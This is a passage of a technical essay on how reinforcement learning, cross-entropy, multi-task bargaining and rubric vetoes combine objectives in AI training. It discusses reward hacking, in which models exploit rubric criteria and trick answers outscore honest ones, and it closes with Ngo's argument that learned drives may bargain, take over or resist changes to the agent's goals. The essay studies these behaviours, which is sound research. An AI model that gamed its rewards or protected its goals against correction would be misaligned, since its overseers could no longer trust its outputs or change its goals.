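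People also match probabilities in games where each player's luck is independent. *To maximize or randomize?* suggests that they may be applying preferences that evolved under shared risks. In the simulations in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, whether cautious animals outcompete risk-takers depends on how each generation produces the next, on the animals' life history and on how the payoffs are distributed. So even for evolution, Garrabrant's conjecture holds only in some environments.

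### Does training compound?

Selection works somewhat like neural network training. Each training step calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the objective, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) explains that selection also moves the frequencies of competing variants along a kind of gradient. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a proof that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent, in a limit, to stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks.

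Training's resemblance to natural selection doesn't make it favor geometric behavior, because offspring counts multiply across rounds while rewards add. Suppose one behavior earns 3 in each of four rounds and 0 in a fifth, while another earns 2 in all five. If the earnings are offspring per parent, the first behavior leaves $3^4 \times 0 = 0$ descendants and the second leaves $2^5 = 32$. If they are instead rewards that act as growth rates, a reward of $r$ multiplies a behavior's weight by $e^r$, so the first behavior grows by a factor of $e^{12}$ and the second by only $e^{10}$. A reward of zero leaves the weight unchanged, and the behavior with the highest total reward grows the most.

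Ordinary gradient training is even less like the shared-weather case. It averages the gradients from a batch of examples and adds a multiple of the result to the parameters. A network that fails on an entire batch still trains on the next one.

Training doesn't automatically produce Kelly betting, even when an agent's earnings compound. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game in which an agent repeatedly stakes part of its wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50% of the stake after heads and losing 40% after tails. Staking everything makes its expected wealth grow by 5% a round, but its typical wealth shrink by about 5%. The Kelly bet is a quarter of its wealth, which makes typical wealth grow by about 0.6% a round.

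The game was a test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, were less reckless than an agent that stakes everything, but still ended up with less than they started with. An engineer could encourage Kelly betting by rewarding the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The logarithm would be part of the reward, and training would still add the rewards up.

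### Cross-entropy punishes zeros

A geometric mean does appear in the first stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict text. The standard objective is to minimize cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. This is the same as maximizing the geometric mean of those probabilities.

Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in three cases and 0.0001 in a fourth, while another gives it 0.5 every time. The first model has the higher arithmetic mean, about 0.68, but its geometric mean is only 0.09, so cross-entropy favors the second. If a model gave zero probability to a token that then appeared, the loss would be infinite.

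Cross-entropy also produces probability matching. If 90% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with one word and 10% with another, the best prediction gives the first word the probability $p$ that maximizes $0.9 \ln p + 0.1 \ln(1-p)$, which is $p = 0.9$. A model scored on how often its guesses were right would do best by always guessing the more common word. So a language model can acquire probability matching, one of the habits Garrabrant cited, without compounding growth or bargaining between its internal parts.

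The cross-entropy penalty grows without limit as the correct answer's probability $p$ approaches 0, but its gradient with respect to that answer's logit stays below 1 in size. Raising the logit slightly raises $\ln p$ at a rate of $1-p$, but raises $p$ itself at a rate of only $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.0001, these rates are 0.9999 and about 0.0001. Cross-entropy therefore gives an unlikely correct answer a gradient close to the maximum, while an objective that averages $p$ gives it almost none.

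*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this difference by training the same kind of image classifier with cross-entropy and with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes average success. Cross-entropy improved the classifier steadily, but REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting accuracy, even when the classifier made many guesses per image.

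### Expected reward does not

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is expected reward, an arithmetic mean. An agent that fails completely at one kind of task loses only that task's share of the average.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed what this does to a model that contains several policies, or ways of responding. In their idealized version, the model picks policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, which is the softmax of a set of logits. If policy $i$ has an average reward of $r_i$, the objective is the sum of $w_i r_i$, and the gradient for each policy's logit is

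$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's current average reward. Policies that do better than average gain weight, which raises the average, and the process continues. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that every policy below the highest reward ends up with a weight approaching zero. Ties don't protect the weaker side either. If two policies share the highest reward but one starts with more weight, the ratio between their weights keeps growing.

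They then built such a model by training Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The two sets of questions are identical apart from the labels. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The pattern held in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

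A logarithm wouldn't have saved Bob here, because B questions weren't in the training data. A geometric mean can protect only what it includes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a similar loss of variety in agents' behavior to the expected-reward objective itself. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 9 and 1 would then have probabilities of 90% and 10%, instead of 100% and zero. This has the same effect as maximizing $9 \ln p_1 + \ln p_2$, which replaces the arithmetic mean with a geometric one.

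### What a reference model can veto

Developers often add a penalty to the reward when a language model moves too far from its earlier version, called the reference model. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best distribution is proportional to the reference model's probability times an exponential of the reward. If the reward is the sum of two components, $r_1$ and $r_2$, this becomes

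$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \times e^{r_1(y)/\beta} \times e^{r_2(y)/\beta}$$

This is a product, as in a logarithmic pool, but only the reference model can veto an answer. If it gives an answer a probability of zero, no reward can make that answer possible. A reward component can't rule out an answer the reference model allows, because the exponential of a finite reward is never zero.

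The reward components can also cancel each other. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a harmful answer loses one point for safety. Its safety factor is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, which is close to a veto. If the answer also gains one point for helpfulness, its helpfulness factor is $e^{10}$, and the two factors multiply to exactly one. The gain fully offsets the safety penalty because the rewards are added inside the exponent.

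The reference model's veto isn't absolute either. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the reference model normally gives every answer some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal distribution then does too. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a billionth of the probability it gives another. The optimal distribution would make the two equally likely if the first answer's reward were higher by $\beta \ln(10^9)$, or about 2.1 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

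Real algorithms only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. The optimum keeps the same form under several changes to the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives this form for GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason, with reward weights that change as the model improves. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives it for training on pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. There, the reward's effective strength depends on the trained model's success rate. For $k = 8$, it is 5.6 times the usual strength if the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and a sixteenth of the usual strength if it succeeds on half.

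The reference model also can't guarantee that its own abilities survive training. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that models could solve at least once in many attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175. In one family of counting puzzles, training raised the share that an earlier version solved on its first attempt from 4% to 28%, but lowered the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

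Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same math dataset in two ways. Supervised training with cross-entropy kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while a reinforcement learning method reduced it on four. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning led by 41% to 36% with a single attempt, but supervised training led by 67% to 55% with 256 attempts. These results are consistent with the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means, but they don't isolate its effect, because supervised training also shows the model solutions it might never have found.

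### Transforming the success rate

For math and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so the reward is simply 1 or 0. The expected reward on a prompt is then the model's success rate $p$ on that prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several common methods maximize the average over prompts of some increasing function $h(p)$. The function depends on how a method scales its updates:

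- REINFORCE, in its basic form, averages over all the sampled answers, which gives $h(p) = p$.
- Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the right ones. Dividing by the number of right answers strengthens the update by a factor of about $1/p$. Since this is the derivative of $\ln p$, the method approximately maximizes the logarithm.
- GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. One over this number is the derivative of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$.

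The derivative of $h$ is the weight that training gives to a small improvement on a prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives formulas for these weights, which produce the following values:

| Success rate on the prompt | Mean success | GRPO | Logarithm, 16 samples | Exact logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

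GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts, as the logarithm does, but it gives just as much to prompts the model has almost mastered.

The logarithm also loses its infinite penalty once a method has to estimate it from samples. If rejection sampling draws $M$ answers per prompt, its weight is $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$, which never exceeds $M$. The function it maximizes is finite at zero, and the gap between never succeeding and always succeeding is

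$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}$$

For eight samples, this is about 2.7, so a prompt the model always fails lowers the score modestly, and the other prompts can make up for it.

Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of these transforms to plain success. If a model can learn to answer every prompt, they noted, all the transforms have the same optimum. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that the logarithm is the natural objective, because supervised learning uses it, and that expected reward is only a first approximation to it. The expansion behind this claim is

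$$\ln p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \dots$$

Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps more terms as the number of samples grows. Davis and Recht had already objected that the analogy with supervised learning breaks down when a prompt has more than one correct answer.

The experiments favor MaxRL. In a maze task, it did better with four samples per prompt than a refined version of REINFORCE did with 128. In training on math problems with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the original model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. In smaller experiments, GRPO and REINFORCE pushed the success rates on individual prompts toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them widely spread, as one would expect if averaging success rates neglects some prompts and averaging their logarithms makes this less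 likely. But the method works only for right-or-wrong rewards and hasn't been shown to help at the scale of the largest models.

### Two tasks that compete

The choice of transform matters when a model can't do well on everything. Suppose a version of the Alice-and-Bob model trains on 90% A questions and 10% B questions, it has to choose a name before seeing the label, and each character always answers its own questions correctly. If the model answers as Alice with probability $q$, its success rate is $q$ on A questions and $1-q$ on B questions.

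| Objective | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 100% | 0% |
| Mean log success, exact | 90% | 10% |
| Mean arcsine transform (GRPO) | 100% | 0% |
| Mean log success, 8 samples | 100% | 0% |
| Mean log success, 16 samples | 93% | 7% |

The first two rows repeat the division of the day under the sum and product rules. The arcsine result may be surprising, since GRPO gives so much weight to hard prompts. But $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the same for $q$ and $1-q$, so both tasks get the same weight at every division. The slope of the objective is

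$$\frac{0.9 - 0.1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

which is always positive, so the commoner task takes everything.

The last two rows show how much depends on the number of samples, $M$. When Alice has all the weight, a small shift toward Bob raises the objective by $0.1M$ per unit of weight moved on B questions, because the weight at zero is $M$, and lowers it by 0.9 on A questions. The shift is a net gain only if $M$ is more than 9. A task that made up 1% of the prompts would need at least 100 samples per prompt to keep any share.

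A real model can read the label, answer as Alice or Bob, and get everything right, but competition between tasks may still be common. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models a network as choosing among strategies shared across prompts. It proves that once strategies specialize, any update that raises average success must lower success on some prompt. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) uses a model in which reinforcement learning can have a break-even difficulty, so that success rises on easier prompts and falls on harder ones. Concave transforms, whose slopes fall as success rises, counteract this pattern. *DecompRL* (2026) notes that they change nothing on a single problem but shift training toward harder problems when there are many.

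### Tasks that never succeed

The exact logarithm gives a hopeless task more weight than any other, but in sampled training such a task usually has no influence. Rejection sampling skips the step when there are no right answers to average. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and if every answer is wrong, every difference is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for any group whose rewards are all the same. The chance that all $G$ answers in a group are wrong is $(1-p)^G$.

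*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that solved only 0.08% of school math problems. At that rate, all eight answers in a group would be wrong 99.4% of the time, so only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step training run would teach the model anything. A better prompt with worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, which made 80% of the groups useful.

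In the same example, sampling greatly weakens the effect of the logarithm. At a success rate of 0.08%, the exact logarithm would push on the logit of success with a strength of 0.9992. With eight samples, the average push is about 0.0064, which is eight times as strong as under plain expected reward but less than a hundredth as strong as under the exact logarithm.

Comparing rewards with a fixed number instead of the group's average partly solves the problem, because wrong answers then count against the model even when there are no right ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that groups in which every answer fails then produce a gradient that, on average, raises the chance of success. With groups of four, a method based on this idea reached 73.8% on school math problems, compared with 28.4% for a variant of GRPO. With groups of eight, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%.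 But penalizing wrong answers doesn't reveal the right one, and the average gradient from all-wrong groups is proportional to the gradient of $p$, which is almost zero when success is almost impossible.

So a drive at zero blocks an option under the product rule, while a task at zero drops out of the calculation in sampled training. Supervised training doesn't lose such tasks, because the data contain the right answer even if the model would never have produced it.

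### Three places for a product

A product can appear in how the objective averages over examples, in how a network's parts combine into an output, and in how a trained system weighs its goals. A product in one of these places does not imply a product in the next.

Barzdukas and colleagues created the original Alice-and-Bob model with supervised training, which normally maximizes a geometric mean, and the model's softmax multiplies the contributions to its logits. Yet it learned a linear mixture, answering as Alice half the time and as Bob the other half, and neither character could veto the other's answers.

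Whether a training objective adds or multiplies doesn't determine how the model combines its goals. Suppose a model trains with cross-entropy on the diary of someone who divides each day by the sum rule and always gives the stronger drive all the time. The model maximizes its geometric mean by predicting that the weaker drive gets no time. Conversely, a model that maximizes an ordinary average of rewards could learn to follow the product rule if the rewards went to the options that rule would choose. Similarly, an animal may have evolved to match probabilities because its ancestors' growth compounded, and still add up its hunger and fear when it decides whether to leave its burrow.

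The objective also averages over the wrong things to protect a drive. Cross-entropy gives something like a veto to each token in the data, and mean log success gives one to each prompt, but neither gives one to a drive such as concern for people. That concern may influence the model's answers to thousands of prompts even if none of those prompts measures how well it is satisfied.

A geometric objective could even work against such a concern. Suppose the concern leads a model to refuse 1% of its training prompts, even though answering them would be rewarded, and the model succeeds on all the others. If the model refuses these prompts 99 times in 100, its mean success falls by about 1%, but its geometric mean falls by about 4.5%. If it refused them every time, the geometric mean would be zero, so maximizing the exact logarithm would put ending the refusals above any other improvement. In sampled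 training, however, a model that always refuses these prompts never produces a rewarded answer to them, so under rejection sampling or GRPO they supply no gradient. The refusals then persist unless training on other prompts happens to remove them.

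## Building a product or a veto into training on purpose

Engineers can also build a product or a veto into training deliberately. Some have put it in the optimizer that updates a network's parameters, some in the reward, and some in the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Only the last kind still operates after training ends.

### Bargaining between gradients

A network that learns several tasks at once has a separate gradient for each, and these can conflict. The usual method adds the tasks' losses, so the task with the largest gradient tends to dominate every update. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each update as a Nash bargain between the tasks.

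Let $g_i$ be the direction in which task $i$'s loss falls fastest, with a length equal to the rate at which it falls. A small change $d$ to the parameters then gives task $i$ a gain of about $g_i \cdot d$. Their method, Nash-MTL, picks the change of limited length that maximizes

$$\sum_i \ln (g_i \cdot d)$$

The zero point is making no update, so every task has to gain from the step $d$. The solution is a weighted sum of the task gradients, where the weight $\alpha_i$ on gradient $g_i$ is proportional to $1/(g_i \cdot d)$. A task that gains little from the step therefore gets a large weight.

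Suppose the two gradients are $(10, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum is $(9.4, 0.8)$, which gives the first task a gain of 94 and the second a loss of 5. With two tasks, Nash-MTL amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them. The direction is then $(0.4, 0.8)$, and the tasks gain 4 and 0.4.

Navon and colleagues compared the method with many others, including one that adds the logarithms of the losses. The table shows how much worse a shared network did, on average, than separate networks for each task. A negative number means the shared network did better.

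| Benchmark | Sum of losses | Sum of log losses | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 properties of molecules (QM9) | 177.6% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Indoor scenes, 3 tasks (NYUv2) | 5.6% | 4.4% | −4.0% |
| Street scenes, 2 tasks (Cityscapes) | 22.6% | 14.1% | 6.8% |

The middle column is a useful control because minimizing the sum of log losses means minimizing the *product* of the losses. This is the opposite of a veto, since a task with almost no loss can make up for any failure elsewhere. But as with Nash-MTL, multiplying one task's loss by a constant changes nothing. Ignoring scale therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement over the plain sum on the molecules, while most of the improvement on the indoor scenes appears only with bargaining.

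In a test with a simulated robot, Nash-MTL had a 91% success rate across ten tasks, compared with 49% for a basic shared network and 90% for a separate network for each task. It took 40.7 seconds per training episode, while the basic network took 7.3 seconds. Recomputing the multipliers only once every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds and lowered the success rate to 87%.

The veto applies to each training step separately, so it doesn't guarantee that a task will end up doing as well as it would have alone. After each step, a task's zero point moves to wherever that step left it, as John and David's did when they traded pizzas. On the indoor scenes, the shared network's average error in estimating the direction of surfaces was 25.26 degrees, slightly worse than the 25.01 degrees of a network that learned only that task.

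A strict veto can also stop training too early. When a task has nothing left to learn, its gradient is zero, so no step can improve it, and the veto blocks every step that would help the other tasks. In theory, this deadlock counts as convergence, even if another task is still failing. In practice, gradients estimated from small batches are rarely exactly zero, but then the noise from a finished task can influence the update as much as the real gradient of an unfinished one.

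### Changing the zero, the weights and the veto

Later work has changed most parts of this bargain. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adds Kalai's weights, so that a main task can count for more than the auxiliary tasks meant to help it. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the formula to merging a network's experts, the specialized subnetworks it switches between. The bargaining parties are then experts instead of tasks, and each contributes a vector of parameters instead of a gradient. The designers still decide what counts as a gain for each expert.

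*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) changes the zero point to an approximate equilibrium, which its optimizer finds before bargaining starts by letting the tasks compete. Each task controls its own block of parameters, and at equilibrium no task can lower its loss by changing only its own block. This resembles the fallback Diffractor proposed to discourage threats, and it has the same weakness, since the zero may depend on which equilibrium the optimizer reaches.

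An optimizer can also protect every task from losing without using a product. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) shows that it can start from an ordinary weighted average of the gradients and move it to the nearest direction that harms no task, and proves that this converges to the same kind of stopping point. The corrected step may leave a task with no gain, which Nash-MTL does not allow, but it prevents a finished task from blocking the rest.

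*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adapts Nash-MTL to training language models with GRPO. For numerical stability, it keeps each objective's multiplier between a small minimum and a fixed maximum, which softens the veto. Under the exact rule, the multiplier grows without limit as an objective's gain approaches zero. With a maximum of 10, it stops growing once the gain falls below 0.1, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a loss on that objective.

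If every answer gets a reward of zero on some objective, that reward supplies no gradient under GRPO. Multiplying a zero gradient by 10 still gives zero, so the bargain can't improve performance on the objective where improvement is most needed.

### Nash welfare as a goal

In reinforcement learning, the parties can be different kinds of reward, or people who want different things from the same agent. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that maximize the expected geometric mean of the parties' total rewards, which economists call Nash social welfare. This rule multiplies the parties' rewards before averaging over chance, so a coin toss that decides which of two parties gets everything scores zero.

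An agent with this goal has to remember what each party has already received. Suppose the totals are 9 and 1. Another unit for the first party raises the geometric mean from 3 to 3.16, but a unit for the second raises it to 4.24, so the agent should help the second. If the totals were 1 and 9, it should help the first instead, even if nothing else had changed. Fan and colleagues therefore modified Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, so that the agent could act differently in the same situation. In their experiments, the modified agent beat agents that used weighted sums, mixtures of the best weighted sums, or fixed policies.

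They also proved that finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to write out as a table. And because every total starts at zero, the score stays at zero until every party has something, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to give anyone the first unit.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on how much welfare an agent loses while it is still learning. With $n$ parties and episodes of $H$ steps, the upper bound for Nash welfare grows as $H^{n+1}$ and the lower bound as $(H/2)^n$. Much of this growth only reflects the scale of Nash welfare, since the product can reach $H^n$ if each party can earn one unit per step.

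The same objective could combine the preferences of different groups of people, but someone would have to choose a zero for each group. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. How well the model fits those choices depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so the choices don't determine where a group's zero should be.

### Rubrics with a veto

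Many tasks for language models have no single right answer that a computer can check. For these tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have another model judge whether each answer meets them. The simplest reward is the share of criteria met. With this reward, an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor criteria. It also encourages reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well.

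Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training, as the model finds new tricks. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a good answer from GPT-4.1. If the judge concludes that the model is exploiting a criterion, it rewrites that criterion or adds a "Resist" criterion that forbids the trick. The reward then becomes

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k$$

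where $r$ is the share of all criteria met, and each $s$ is 1 if the answer meets a Resist criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are ten criteria, one of them a Resist criterion. A trick answer that meets the other nine would get 0.9 from the plain average, beating an honest answer that gets 0.7. With the veto, the trick answer gets zero.

In experiments with two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, CARE was the only method whose win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers kept improving over 300 training steps. That advantage comes from the full method, which also rewrites ordinary criteria and adds stricter ones when it finds no trick.

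*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that used vetoes in a similar way. The researchers found that their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, so they examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, wrote a rubric against the tricks they found, and used it in all later stages of training. An answer that fails a critical criterion of this kind can lose the reward from every other criterion. The researchers report that the new rubric prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and let them train for longer.

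The model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, though its score on one instruction-following test fell from 83.6 to 81.7. These figures compare the finished model with the model before training, so we can't tell from them how much the veto itself helped or hurt.

A criterion labeled essential has a veto only if the scoring enforces it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tells the model writing its rubrics that omitting an essential item "invalidates the response", but also asks it to give each item a weight. If a developer then adds up the weights, a response that omits an essential item loses only that item's share of the score. *V-Rubrics* (2026) enforces its veto more strictly. If the judge confirms a serious error in an answer to a question about an image, the answer loses credit for its other criteria, and even for a correct final answer. But the judge sees only the answer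 and the criterion, not the image, so the veto's accuracy depends on how well the criterion is worded.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) limits each veto to one part of the reward. It groups the criteria into dimensions, and a dimension counts only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent medical care. The dimensions are then added up, so with four equal dimensions, an answer that delays urgent care could still get three quarters of the reward. Garrabrant does the reverse, adding within each cluster, where gains and losses can cancel, and multiplying across clusters.

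### When the judge is wrong or every answer fails

Even a strict veto on single answers is only a finite penalty over many answers, because training averages the rewards. Suppose a trick earns full reward when the judge misses it and nothing otherwise, while an honest answer earns 0.7. The trick earns more on average if the judge misses it more than 70% of the time. Similarly, a model that violates a Resist criterion in 1% of its answers loses only about 1% of its average reward.

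False alarms limit how many vetoes a rubric can have. If each of 20 vetoes wrongly rejects 2% of good answers, independently of the others, about a third of the good answers get no reward. Under plain averaging, the same mistakes would lower a good answer's expected reward by at most 2%.

Vetoes also make it harder to learn from failure. If 95% of a model's answers violate a Resist criterion, all eight answers in a group will violate it about 66% of the time. The model then learns nothing from the group's rewards, even if some answers were much better than others. An average would still reward those differences.

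Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by removing prompts on which the starting model scored very low or very high. They also taught the model to follow instructions reliably before giving it more open-ended tasks. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights people assigned for the final evaluation but focuses training on the criteria from which the current model can learn. Both approaches do the opposite of an exact logarithm, which would put the most training pressure on whatever the model always fails.

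### Soft maximin

Some researchers have proposed concave scoring for safety, so that an agent gives more weight to avoiding a loss than to making an equal gain. The strictest version is maximin, which counts only the worst-performing objective. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of maximin that let the other objectives count a little.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several concave functions. The one that did best overall gives an objective with value $x$ a score of

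$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

and adds the scores. When all the values are positive, this is the product rule with a floor of 1, because the agent in effect multiplies the values of $x+1$. An objective at zero contributes a factor of 1, so it has no veto.

Below zero, the penalty grows very quickly. A gain of about 4.6 on another objective can offset a loss of 1, but offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 190 million, so large losses are nearly vetoed. How large a loss must be depends on the units. If all the values were divided by 100, the loss of 3 would become 0.03, and a gain of about 0.03 could offset it. Adding 1 inside the logarithm avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it makes the result depend on the scale of the values, which doesn't matter under the product rule.

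They tested the function in small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop them on the way, breaking them. It has one objective for delivering bottles quickly and another for not leaving any on the ground. A separate score, hidden from the agent, also penalizes lasting damage. The table gives this score after training.

| Gridworld | Sum | Sum, safety × 100 | Threshold | Soft maximin |
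|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Pushing a box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

The threshold rule gives safety priority until it reaches a set level, and only then counts the main objective. Soft maximin matched this rule in three gridworlds but fell far behind in the one with the box, where dividing the main reward by 100 raised its score to 40. A plain sum did just as well everywhere once the safety objective was weighted 100 times as heavily. Concavity therefore achieved nothing here that a well-chosen weight couldn't, though soft maximin did better than the sum in three of the four gridworlds before any rescaling.

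Soft maximin had a clearer advantage during learning. On the breakable bottles task, it averaged 6.5 over the training episodes, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule. The threshold agent sometimes got stuck because every action that could finish the task seemed too risky, and it gave almost no weight to finishing until it met the safety threshold. Soft maximin always gave the main objective some weight, so it kept learning. In a different gridworld, it ended up with slightly less food and drink than an older concave rule that barely rewarded gains, but it collected far more of a valuable extra resource.

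### What remains after training

Smith and colleagues' agents keep a separate estimate of each objective's long-run value and apply the concave function whenever they choose an action. Fan and colleagues also built their nonlinear rule into action selection. After training, these agents do combine objectives as intended, because programmers wrote the rule into them. But the programmers also supplied the list of objectives, their scales and their zero points.

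Nash-MTL and rubric training leave only a set of parameters. The model may have learned to avoid the tricks that the vetoes penalized without learning to apply a veto itself.

Suppose one model picks the answer with the highest $q \times s$, where $q$ is quality and $s$ is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a trick. Another picks the answer with the highest $q + 2s$. If quality never exceeds 1 in training, both models prefer any honest answer of positive quality to every trick, and both get the same reward. Now suppose a later situation offers a trick of quality 3.5 and an honest answer of quality 1. The model that multiplies scores the trick 0 and the honest answer 1, so it picks the honest answer. The model that adds scores them 3.5 and 3, so it picks the trick.

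Benchmarks of writing and instruction-following can't distinguish these two models. To distinguish them, a test would have to offer the trained model much larger gains from a violation than it saw in training, and check whether any of these gains changes its choice.

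## Would learned drives bargain, or would one take over?

When a network acquires its drives through training, no programmer decides how they should combine. Whether a weak drive keeps any influence then depends on how the system changes as it becomes more capable and starts to examine its own goals. Experiments on language models haven't settled whether the drives would compromise or one would take over, and few are directly relevant.

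### Drives as members of a coalition

Ngo has argued for both outcomes. He wrote that as an agent becomes more intelligent, it tends to reinterpret its goals as special cases of simpler, more general ones, a process he calls systematization. At the limit, this would produce a "squiggle-maximizer", an agent whose only goal is to create as much as possible of some pattern that people would find worthless. In *Coalitional agency*, he argued that the process might stop earlier because people, or the AI itself, may try to prevent it. An agent generally has reason to protect its current goals, since once they changed, it would no longer want them back.

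It can't simply freeze them, though, because goals depend on concepts, and concepts change. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven. On learning that souls don't exist, the believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while alive. Keeping it unchanged would mean basing decisions on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God existed. Ngo therefore expects agents to compromise between preserving their goals and simplifying them, and he models the compromise as a bargain. The model rests on three assumptions:

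1. An agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests.
2. The agent also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop.
3. Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behavior, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

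Under these assumptions, the result depends heavily on the order in which the agent acquired its drives. A simple drive that gained influence early can keep it after other drives have become far more sophisticated, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. If he is right, both a concern for people and a bad habit might survive later training if they formed early.

The third assumption also gives people outside the system some leverage. Ngo suggests that a drive on their side could gain influence over the other drives because it could easily warn people about them, even if it never did.

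He doesn't consider any of the assumptions obvious. The first seems plausible to him for large subagents, such as one that corresponds to a broad worldview, but less so for small ones. He takes from Garrabrant the argument that a bargain between agents needn't satisfy the standard axioms, and he would like to find another axiom to replace independence.

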